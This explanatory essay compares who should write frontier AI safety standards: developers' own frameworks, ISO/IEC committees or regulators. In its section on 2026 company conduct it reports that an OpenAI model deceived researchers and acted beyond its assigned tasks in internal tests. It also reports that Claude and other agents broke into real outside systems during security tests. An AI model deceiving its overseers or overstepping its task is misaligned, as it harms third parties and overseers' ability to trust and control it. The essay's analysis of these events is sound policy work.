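# Should frontier AI safety standards come from developers, consensus bodies or regulators?

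## What is a safety standard, and who can write one?

A safety standard for frontier AI is a written statement of what a developer must do or show for a system to count as acceptably safe. Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Three kinds of organization write these standards. Developers publish their own. Consensus bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), have committees that write standards by agreement among interested parties. Regulators, meaning public authorities with legal power to set or enforce requirements, can make a standard binding. All three were working on AI safety standards in 2026. People who disagree about which of them should be in charge often have different parts of the work in mind.

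### Standards, laws, frameworks and tests

The official definition of "standard" is narrow. ISO and the IEC, its sister organisation for electrical technology, define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules or guidelines for common and repeated use, in wording reproduced by Croatia's national standards body, HZN. Under that definition a company cannot write a standard at all, which would settle the dispute over authorship. *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, uses the word more loosely, to mean a detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough", and notes that such an account can exist without a standards organisation having codified it. The looser sense is more useful here, though a company's rules for itself may lack even mutual agreement. ISO conceded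 in *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) that standards from outside the formal system may be "perfectly valid and relevant for their purpose".

Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary. The US Commerce Department's guide to the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* makes the same distinction between voluntary "standards" and the "technical regulations" that governments impose. A law can copy a standard, refer to it, or accept compliance with it as evidence of good conduct.

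A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It normally sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards, and covers internal matters such as who approves a release. A framework therefore contains safety standards that a developer sets for itself, in the loose sense of "standard".

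A safety standard specifies which test to run on a model and which score is too high. The test itself only provides a measurement. If a model correctly answers 70% of several hundred virology questions, for example, that figure alone doesn't establish whether the score is too high.

Standards also differ in what they require. A performance standard sets a result that the product must achieve, while a process standard sets out what the organisation must do, such as assess risks, keep records and name a responsible manager. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a process standard. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes standards of this type as governing how an organisation runs its processes overall, with risk management as only one component. A developer could follow such a standard faithfully and still release a dangerous model, because following the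 required process does not guarantee a safe result. The trade agreement therefore favours performance requirements over ones that dictate a product's design. But a performance standard is only as good as the available measurements, and these are poor for many of the dangers of frontier AI, which is a respectable reason for starting with process standards.

### Four jobs inside one requirement

A safety standard might require that a model not give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, has a similar threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Before wording like this restrains anyone, someone has to choose a risk tolerance, write a technical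 requirement, check conformity and punish breaches.

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk to the public that a standard accepts. WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, a list of standards terms, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and no laboratory can determine what is unacceptable. In the invented requirement the choice hides in the word "substantial". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, bring it into the open with a simple product. For each route to an attack,

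expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

The model's contribution is the difference between that figure with AI and without it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 novices try each year, that one attempt in 10,000 would succeed unaided, and that a success kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. A model that doubles the chance of success adds another 100, even though almost every novice still fails. Whether that increase is substantial depends on how much risk people should have to bear in exchange for the model's benefits. Biological evidence can't settle that question, and for now it can't supply the inputs to the calculation either. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological risk, they found the evidence too thin to support a number.

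Older industries have numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the US aviation limit, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A footnote in the paper adds that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

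Frontier AI has no counterpart to these limits. Developers use capability thresholds as a stand-in, mostly without stating the risk tolerance behind them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework at 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without defining one. Legislators have not set a tolerance either. Anterola and colleagues report that two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people or by more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets how large a harm must be to count, but not what probability of such a harm is acceptable.

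Writing the technical requirement is a different kind of work. For the pathogen rule, it might require testers to recruit people with a science degree but no laboratory training, give half of them the model and half only a search engine, set them all a harmless stand-in task, and fail the model if its users complete more steps than the search-engine group by over a set margin. Each clause raises specialist questions, such as how long the volunteers get and whether testers first try to remove the model's safeguards, as a determined attacker would. A company's own biologists could draft this, and so could a consensus committee or a government laboratory with access to secret intelligence about real threats.

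The people who draft a safety test also partly decide how much risk to tolerate. If they allow a gap of 25% between the two groups instead of 5%, they accept more risk, whatever the legislature intended. A public authority controls the tolerance only if it states one precisely enough to bind the drafters, and "substantial" is too vague to do that.

Checking whether a product or company meets a standard is called conformity assessment. Under the Commerce Department's guide, this includes laboratory testing, certification by an outside body and assessment of a manufacturer's quality system, as well as the supplier's own declaration. So an independent laboratory could repeat the pathogen trial, or the company could announce that its model passed. Current practice is closer to the second. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on internal proprietary tests, which makes it hard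 for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Finally, both public authorities and private parties can punish a developer that breaks a standard. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and widely read proposal, describes how a public authority could name the offender, fine it, deny it access to the market, or withdraw its licence where the law requires one. Among private parties, Brundage lists insurers that could set criteria for cover, investors who could examine safety before lending, and corporate customers who could write standards into their purchasing rules. A company can also penalise itself by holding back a product, though it then bears the whole cost of that decision.

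A different party could do each job. A legislature could choose the tolerance, an ISO committee could write the test, an audit firm could run it and a regulator could impose the fine. One company could also do the first three alone. Brundage, like Anderljung and colleagues, divides AI governance into three parts, roughly standards, information and enforcement, which puts choosing the tolerance and drafting the tests together under "standards". Separating them matters because engineers' understanding of the model is a reason to let them draft a test, but it doesn't justify letting them decide how many expected deaths are tolerable.

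A current American arrangement separates the job of checking from the others by giving it to outsiders. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, while the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The auditors are therefore due to be in place before the standards they will check against.

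### One example from each source

Anthropic's policy, which the company calls a voluntary framework, is an example of a standard written by a developer. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. For the weapons threshold described above, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individual users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. Such an argument, when structured and backed by evidence, is called a safety case. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle the matter, and concedes that one actor's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It therefore wants third parties to judge which arguments are adequate. It expects that this might eventually happen through national regulation, with standards organisations and auditors reviewing arguments in the shorter run.

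ISO/IEC 42001 is the example from a consensus body, but it is an awkward fit for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this standard and ISO/IEC 23894, which covers AI risk management, mainly address narrow AI systems and largely predate general-purpose models. Neither was written with the pathogen problem in mind.

The leading example of a regulator's standard is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose three chapters the European Commission released in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but Georgetown University's research centre CSET describes it as operational guidance on how to meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The chairs of the safety and security chapter describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting. In Commitment 4, signatories agree to specify their own criteria for acceptable risk, so developers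 still choose how much risk to tolerate within the regulator's regime.

Standards can also move from one source to another. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed a path in which developers pilot a practice with academics and civil society, the practice matures into a national and then an international standard, and it finally becomes a legal requirement. Part of this has happened. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The practice seems to have become law before there was an international standard on frontier AI. Such a standard would have had some influence through trade law, since WTO members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Whichever path a standard takes, its first author has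 an advantage, because later authors tend to start from the existing text.

### Four tests for comparing them

Capture means steering a standard or a regulator towards the interests of a party it should restrain and away from the public's. The observable evidence is who sits on the drafting group and who pays for their time. A company's own framework does poorly by that measure, since the company employs the people who write it. But this evidence shows only an opportunity for capture, and developers sometimes want strict common rules, since, as Anterola and colleagues observe, a company's safeguards do less good if its rivals adopt none, and a rival with weaker triggers puts pressure on everyone else to match them. A change to the text that helps the restrained party and has no safety reason is better evidence of capture. Brundage suggests that having several independent sources of demand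 for a standard, rather than governments alone, would give partial protection.

Speed is easier to measure, by counting the months from proposal to published text and between revisions. Anthropic's version history shows five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter took nine months from appointment to final text. ISO reviews its standards every five years, as Ziosi and colleagues noted in their 2025 comparison. These three figures measure slightly different things. Speed also makes it easier to weaken a standard, since an author who can tighten a rule in five weeks can loosen it just as fast.

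Technical depth is how well a standard's writers understand the system and whether they can specify tests that detect the danger. It can be judged by whether the standard caught hazards that people already knew about. Sometimes reading the text is enough. Anterola and colleagues found thresholds for cyberattack capability in the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, although Anthropic continued to evaluate models for it. More often the evidence comes from incidents and from faults that outside testers find after a product has passed. A record without incidents proves little when the feared event is rare, since a standard that allowed a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster each year would probably go decades without one.

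Legitimacy means that the people affected by a standard have grounds to accept its author's right to set it. Expertise alone does not provide it, as setting a tolerance for expected deaths shows. We can judge legitimacy by who could object before the text became final, and whether anyone had to answer them. ISO (1976) once defined a standard as requiring the "consensus or general approval of all interests affected by it". Current ISO/IEC procedures describe consensus as requiring "the resolution of substantial objections", and the code of good practice attached to the trade agreement gives interested parties in other member countries 60 days to comment before a standardising body adopts a text. Members of the public have no comparable right to object to a company's framework. They can usually challenge a regulator's standard through courts and elections, which are slow but can overturn the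 result. Resolving objections also takes time, so an author who gains legitimacy by hearing them will usually work more slowly.

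## What do developers' own safety frameworks require, and have companies kept to them?

Developers can write safety standards quickly because they need nobody else's consent. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before any law required one. The three frameworks use different terms for much the same procedure. The company names a hazard, sets a capability threshold, tests its models against that threshold, adds safeguards when a model reaches it, and then decides whether to release the model.

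### One threshold, start to finish

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, as opposed to copies of known ones, that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic believes the main barrier today is that very few people have the skill to cause such an event. A model therefore crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design, test and release a weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, that the team would otherwise need. Such a team might have millions of dollars and the help of recent PhDs from top programmes.

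Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. This fixed baseline is a good choice because, if the company compared each model with the one before, many small improvements could add up to a dangerous increase in capability without any single model exceeding the threshold.

Testing is the vaguest step in Anthropic's framework, and the current version names no test in advance. The company's own specialists gather evaluations and other evidence, then draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Earlier versions of the framework were more exact. The first included a sixfold safety buffer between the models under test and the threshold. Anthropic removed the buffer in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise margin.

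If a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against known weapons. These include filters that screen for dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways past the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In a separate column, Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, including safeguards that even well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat and security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic writes that it expects to meet its industry recommendation continuously for the known-weapons threshold, but it makes no such statement in the row for novel weapons.

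The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the company's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little to the danger other developers' systems already pose.

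### How the three compare

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follow the same steps with different triggers.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and AI research, with a separate approach to misalignment |
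| Halting | Promises to delay its most capable models only if it clearly leads, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards | No release at High without adequate safeguards; at Critical, safeguards during development too | No general release at a critical level until an internal body accepts a safety case |
| Outside review | Compulsory only for the most capable models with heavily redacted reports, or when the trust asks | Optional | Optional |
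| Who changes the text | Chief executive and scaling officer propose, board approves after consulting the trust | Company leadership, with oversight from a board committee | Google |

OpenAI has the firmest halting rule on paper, because a model at the Critical level should trigger safeguards before anyone outside the company can use it. Anthropic has gone furthest on outside review. Since April 2026, its trust has been able to demand a review and has had to approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers see a nearly complete report and can publish their criticism.

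The conditions that would automatically trigger that review are a long way from being met, though. A model would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or the pace of AI progress would have to double, plausibly because of automated research. The public version of the report would also have to omit information that an outside researcher would consider important. None of the three frameworks allows anyone outside the company to block a release or veto an amendment.

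### Why let companies write their own?

The best argument for letting developers write their own safety standards is their access to the models. A developer can test a model before safeguards are added, knows what went into the training, and can see how its own staff use versions that the public has never heard of. It also employs much of the relevant expertise. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how quickly a developer can correct its own standard. In February 2026 the company described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and by 2 April Anthropic had specified the first. In July it revised the definition again to clarify that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The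 company admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize", and a committee would probably have found it no easier.

Company practice also gave legislators in Europe, California and New York a template for their laws. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) urged Chinese regulators to require frameworks as well. Seventeen companies in China had already signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and the following July the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that can halt development or release. But DeepSeek, one of the seventeen, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results.

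In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses the term "Race to the Top" for his theory of how good practice spreads. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He describes similar pressure from customers and the media, and expects rivals to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them.

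Amodei has a stake in the matter, and outsiders can't easily check his story about hiring. The timing fits his story, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. But governments were also pushing for frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish them, and most existing frameworks came after that promise.

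### Promises that changed

According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, still opened with Anthropic's "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

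Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic presented the rewrite as reinforcing what had worked and adding transparency. The policy's more specific reason is that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks every developer should do, and declined to bind itself unilaterally to the latter.

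*Time* magazine reported the change as the company dropping its flagship safety pledge, which is a fair description of the text. The old promise depended on the risk from Anthropic's own models, while the new promises to delay depend largely on what other companies do. One of these applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Such a lead must be rare, because Amodei says that the American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stopped while careless ones pressed on, had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had been tested.

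A serious defence of the new version is that a promise a company would break under pressure is worth little, and may do harm if it misleads legislators into thinking the problem is under control. The new version also created the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic commits to saying when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if its marginal contribution is small. Outsiders therefore get more information than before, but have fewer commitments they can rely on.

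Anthropic's smaller amendments also mostly loosened its commitments. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, the company found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required buffer. It judged the danger minimal in every case. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the next level's evaluations before reaching the current level. In May it exempted attacks by sophisticated insiders from its stricter security standard, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model.

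Each change came with a safety reason, and some of the reasons are good. The insider exemption was justified on the grounds that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, which theft by an insider would barely affect. But the company bound by the policy was the only judge of whether its reasons were good enough. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the conclusion relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. A suspicious reader would say that Anthropic changed the threshold because the model was about to reach it. However, flaws in a threshold are hard to see until a model gets close to it, and a company that answers only to itself has no good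 way to show which explanation is right.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

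These conditions rule out quiet imitation, but they don't fix a flaw in marginal reasoning, which is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first unguarded model causes an expected 100 deaths a year and each later one adds only 10, because attackers already have most of what they need. Five such models would cause 140 expected deaths a year, yet four of the five companies could each truthfully report a marginal risk of only 10.

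The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers that OpenAI tracks, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI said persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to the company's earlier "Critical" level, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The EU code treats harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, so OpenAI's omission looks more like a choice than a technical finding. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally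 did not state how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. Without that requirement, a company can comply by installing a safeguard and declaring it sufficient.

OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how it meets the Californian and European rules. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond those rules. The company can amend these extra practices without breaking any law.

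Google's clearest lapse was its delay in publishing safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had promised governments that it would report on the safety of significant new models, but it opened this one to the public in late March 2025 and published no model card, the document that normally describes a model's testing, for about three weeks. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available, although people were already using it. Google was therefore using its own definition of a release to decide when its promise applied.

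Competition explains all three companies' concessions. A developer that holds a model back for safety takes the whole loss, while much of the benefit goes to others. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support international tools for slowing down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, though he believes a race to the top can counteract it.

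### What outside graders found

The most detailed grading is the 2025 study of twelve frameworks that gave Google DeepMind 4% for setting a risk tolerance. Its researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries, covering how the company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process. Total scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks specified the capability at which development would pause.

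The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, assesses companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, a panel of independent experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent extremely capable AI from escaping control. The institute's campaigning is a reason for some caution about its choice of indicators, but its ranking of the companies is not obviously self-serving.

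Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared frontier companies' voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including the US regime for medical devices and the EU's AI Act. He included the commitments because they govern the most capable systems in practice. He asked the same six questions of each arrangement, such as whether an independent forum can impose consequences and whether the people affected can contest a decision, and rated the answers on a four-point scale from strong to failing. He considers the voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six. The ratings are one person's, and Rost notes that six cases cannot show whether oversight is weak because the technology is so capable or because the companies designed it that way.

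A low grade for a company's safety framework does not prove bad conduct, since a company with a vague framework could still behave cautiously. A company could also ignore a precise framework.

### What companies did in 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, its highest threshold, in its forthcoming flagship model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached that conclusion only the night before. Few regulators could match that speed. GPT-6 Astra went on sale early the next month.

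Weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a follow-up, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal had found that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The decision had a commercial cost, because OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But the loss was limited, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Deception is not one of the three categories in the 2025 framework, so the model seems to have missed an internal standard that outsiders could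 not have read beforehand.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and no incident prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the news came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a company might be especially reluctant to announce a delay. This is the best available evidence against the view that competitive pressure always overrides safety. However, Anthropic's written policy did not require the delay, so the company was raising its own standard, and it will also decide when it has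 met that standard.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving its successors. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of such waits using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called Dario Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that very low risk would require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. No company can adopt either on its own. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible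 nor desirable.

The strongest evidence against self-imposed standards comes from cybersecurity tests of the models. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company put part of the blame on the models, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

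Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. The Australian prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI says that it has since tightened its requirements and that this is slowing its releases.

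Safety frameworks rely on testing to reveal danger, and most of their safeguards come after testing, but these agents did their damage during it. The reporting schedule wasn't designed to warn the victims either. Under Anthropic's policy, Risk Reports come out every three to six months, and the company has 30 days to publish an analysis of an unusually risky internal model. The companies deserve some credit for disclosing embarrassing facts, since much of the criticism depends on those disclosures. But the disclosures also show that publishing a framework did not ensure basic precautions, such as checking that a hacking exercise was cut off from the internet.

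The New York Times reported that OpenAI had not heeded warnings from its staff. Employees are often the only people who can notice when a company breaches its own standard, and Anthropic's policy has more detailed provisions for them than for most outsiders. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously to someone other than the officer in charge of the policy. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public. If an investigation confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell its board, but it can decide whether to tell the public.

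## How do consensus bodies write standards, and what have they produced for AI?

The members of ISO and the IEC are national standards bodies, which can nominate company staff to take part as experts. No company can issue an ISO standard alone, or rewrite one because a rival has released something riskier. A joint committee of the two, SC 42, handles artificial intelligence. Since 5 October 2026 both organisations have worked under a single rulebook, which ISO (2026) announced to its committees in May.

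### From proposal to publication

The rulebook, the *Directives* of ISO/IEC (2026), divides the work into seven stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | A committee studies a subject that may not be mature enough for a standard | Lapses after 24 months |
| Proposal | Countries vote on whether to start | 12-week ballot, or 8 weeks if the chair shortens it |
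| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Committee sets a target date |
| Committee | Countries comment on the draft and try to reach consensus | Committee sets a target date |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment on the full draft | Draft must get this far within 30 months |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | Draft must get this far within 36 months |
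| Publication | ISO and the IEC issue the standard | Committee sets a target date |

Only national bodies vote, but non-profit organisations with an international membership, such as trade associations and professional societies, can join as "liaisons". Committees must treat liaisons' comments the same way as those from national bodies.

Suppose that on a committee of 40 participating countries, 14 vote for a proposed standard, six vote against it with reasons, four vote against it without reasons, six abstain and ten don't reply. The rules exclude abstentions and unexplained votes against, so 14 of the 20 remaining votes are in favour, just over the required two-thirds. The project goes ahead if at least five of the supporters also name experts to work on it. About a third of the members can therefore start a standard, but they would have more trouble finishing one, because ISO has long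 required that no more than a quarter of the votes in later ballots be negative, and six out of 20 is 30%.

Consensus is a separate test from these votes. ISO and the IEC define it as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. A lone objector can't veto a text if the others have seriously tried to meet the objection. But the committee's leaders have to judge which objectors are important. If every frontier developer except one accepted a pass mark for a biological weapons test, the leaders would have to decide whether that developer was an important part of the interests concerned.

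An older edition of the ISO/IEC rules lists experts' time and travel among the costs of making a standard. ISO and IEC don't pay the experts, so the experts' employers usually do. A large developer can keep an engineer on a committee for years as part of the job, but a university scientist or a charity may need a grant to attend.

The whole process takes three years on average, according to the Enterprise Engagement Alliance's *Enterprise Engagement and ISO Standards eBook*. That fits the time limits in the rulebook, which allow one extension of up to 12 months. The limits exclude time that laboratories spend comparing their results on a new test. This is a sensible rule that would probably apply often to frontier AI, though the models would keep improving during the comparisons. Committees are also supposed to cancel or convert a project that would finish so late that the market had already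 adopted something else, which could easily be company safety frameworks.

### How a voluntary text gains legal force

In the European Union, the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a text supporting a particular law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once they publish it, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard, and following it brings a presumption of conformity. For example, the AI Act will require a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to have a quality management system. If the company follows the harmonised standard on that subject, an authority that doubts its compliance has to show what is wrong. The company may ignore the standard, but then it must prove by other means that it meets the law.

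American agencies can make a private standard binding by naming it in a regulation without reprinting it, a practice called incorporation by reference. A 1995 statute, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, tells federal agencies to use consensus standards where practical. The Office of the Federal Register must approve each incorporation, and its approval covers only the edition named. The workplace safety rule on hard hats, for instance, names particular dated editions of an industry standard. When a committee improves its standard, the old edition stays in force until the agency amends its rule. That delay is tolerable for hard hats but would be a serious defect for tests of frontier models.

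The American route is stricter in that a company usually has to follow the named standard, while a European company can choose another method. The American route also requires a regulation that names the standard, and Congress had passed no binding AI legislation as of early 2026, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). California's SB 53 creates a looser link by requiring large frontier developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards, which they can do without adopting any particular standard.

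### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known consensus standard for AI. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to treat those risks, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and information for users, and the organisation must justify any it omits. An outside auditor can certify the management system, normally for three years with a yearly check.

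The organisation also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives novices real help with a pathogen. Its managers hold the required meeting, judge the risk acceptable under the company's criteria, record their reasons and release the model. An auditor would find the policy, assessment and signed decision in order. The auditor could object if the managers had skipped the assessment or ignored their own criteria, but the standard contains no biological test that the model must pass.

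Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. About a year and a half later, it began to disclose the break-ins by Claude models during security tests. Auditors certify a way of working and don't guarantee any particular exercise, so the break-ins don't prove that the auditors made a mistake. They do show that a customer can infer little from the certificate about what a model might do. However, isolating such tests from the internet is a routine control that a good management system should enforce.

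Ziosi and colleagues found that general risk management standards call for things developers' frameworks often leave vague, including adequate resources, a stated link between test results and the likelihood and severity of harm, and an assessment of whether safeguards work. But some frameworks provide for reporting serious incidents, which ISO's general risk standard and its AI counterpart don't explicitly address, and several mention testing by outsiders, which the standards rarely do.

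### Work aimed at newer models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to shorten the slow early stages. In its "zero drafts" project, begun in 2025, NIST staff collect suggestions from anyone interested, write a preliminary text and hand it to a standards body, which takes it through the usual consensus process. This gives a public agency some of the advantage of writing the first draft, and lets people comment without joining a committee.

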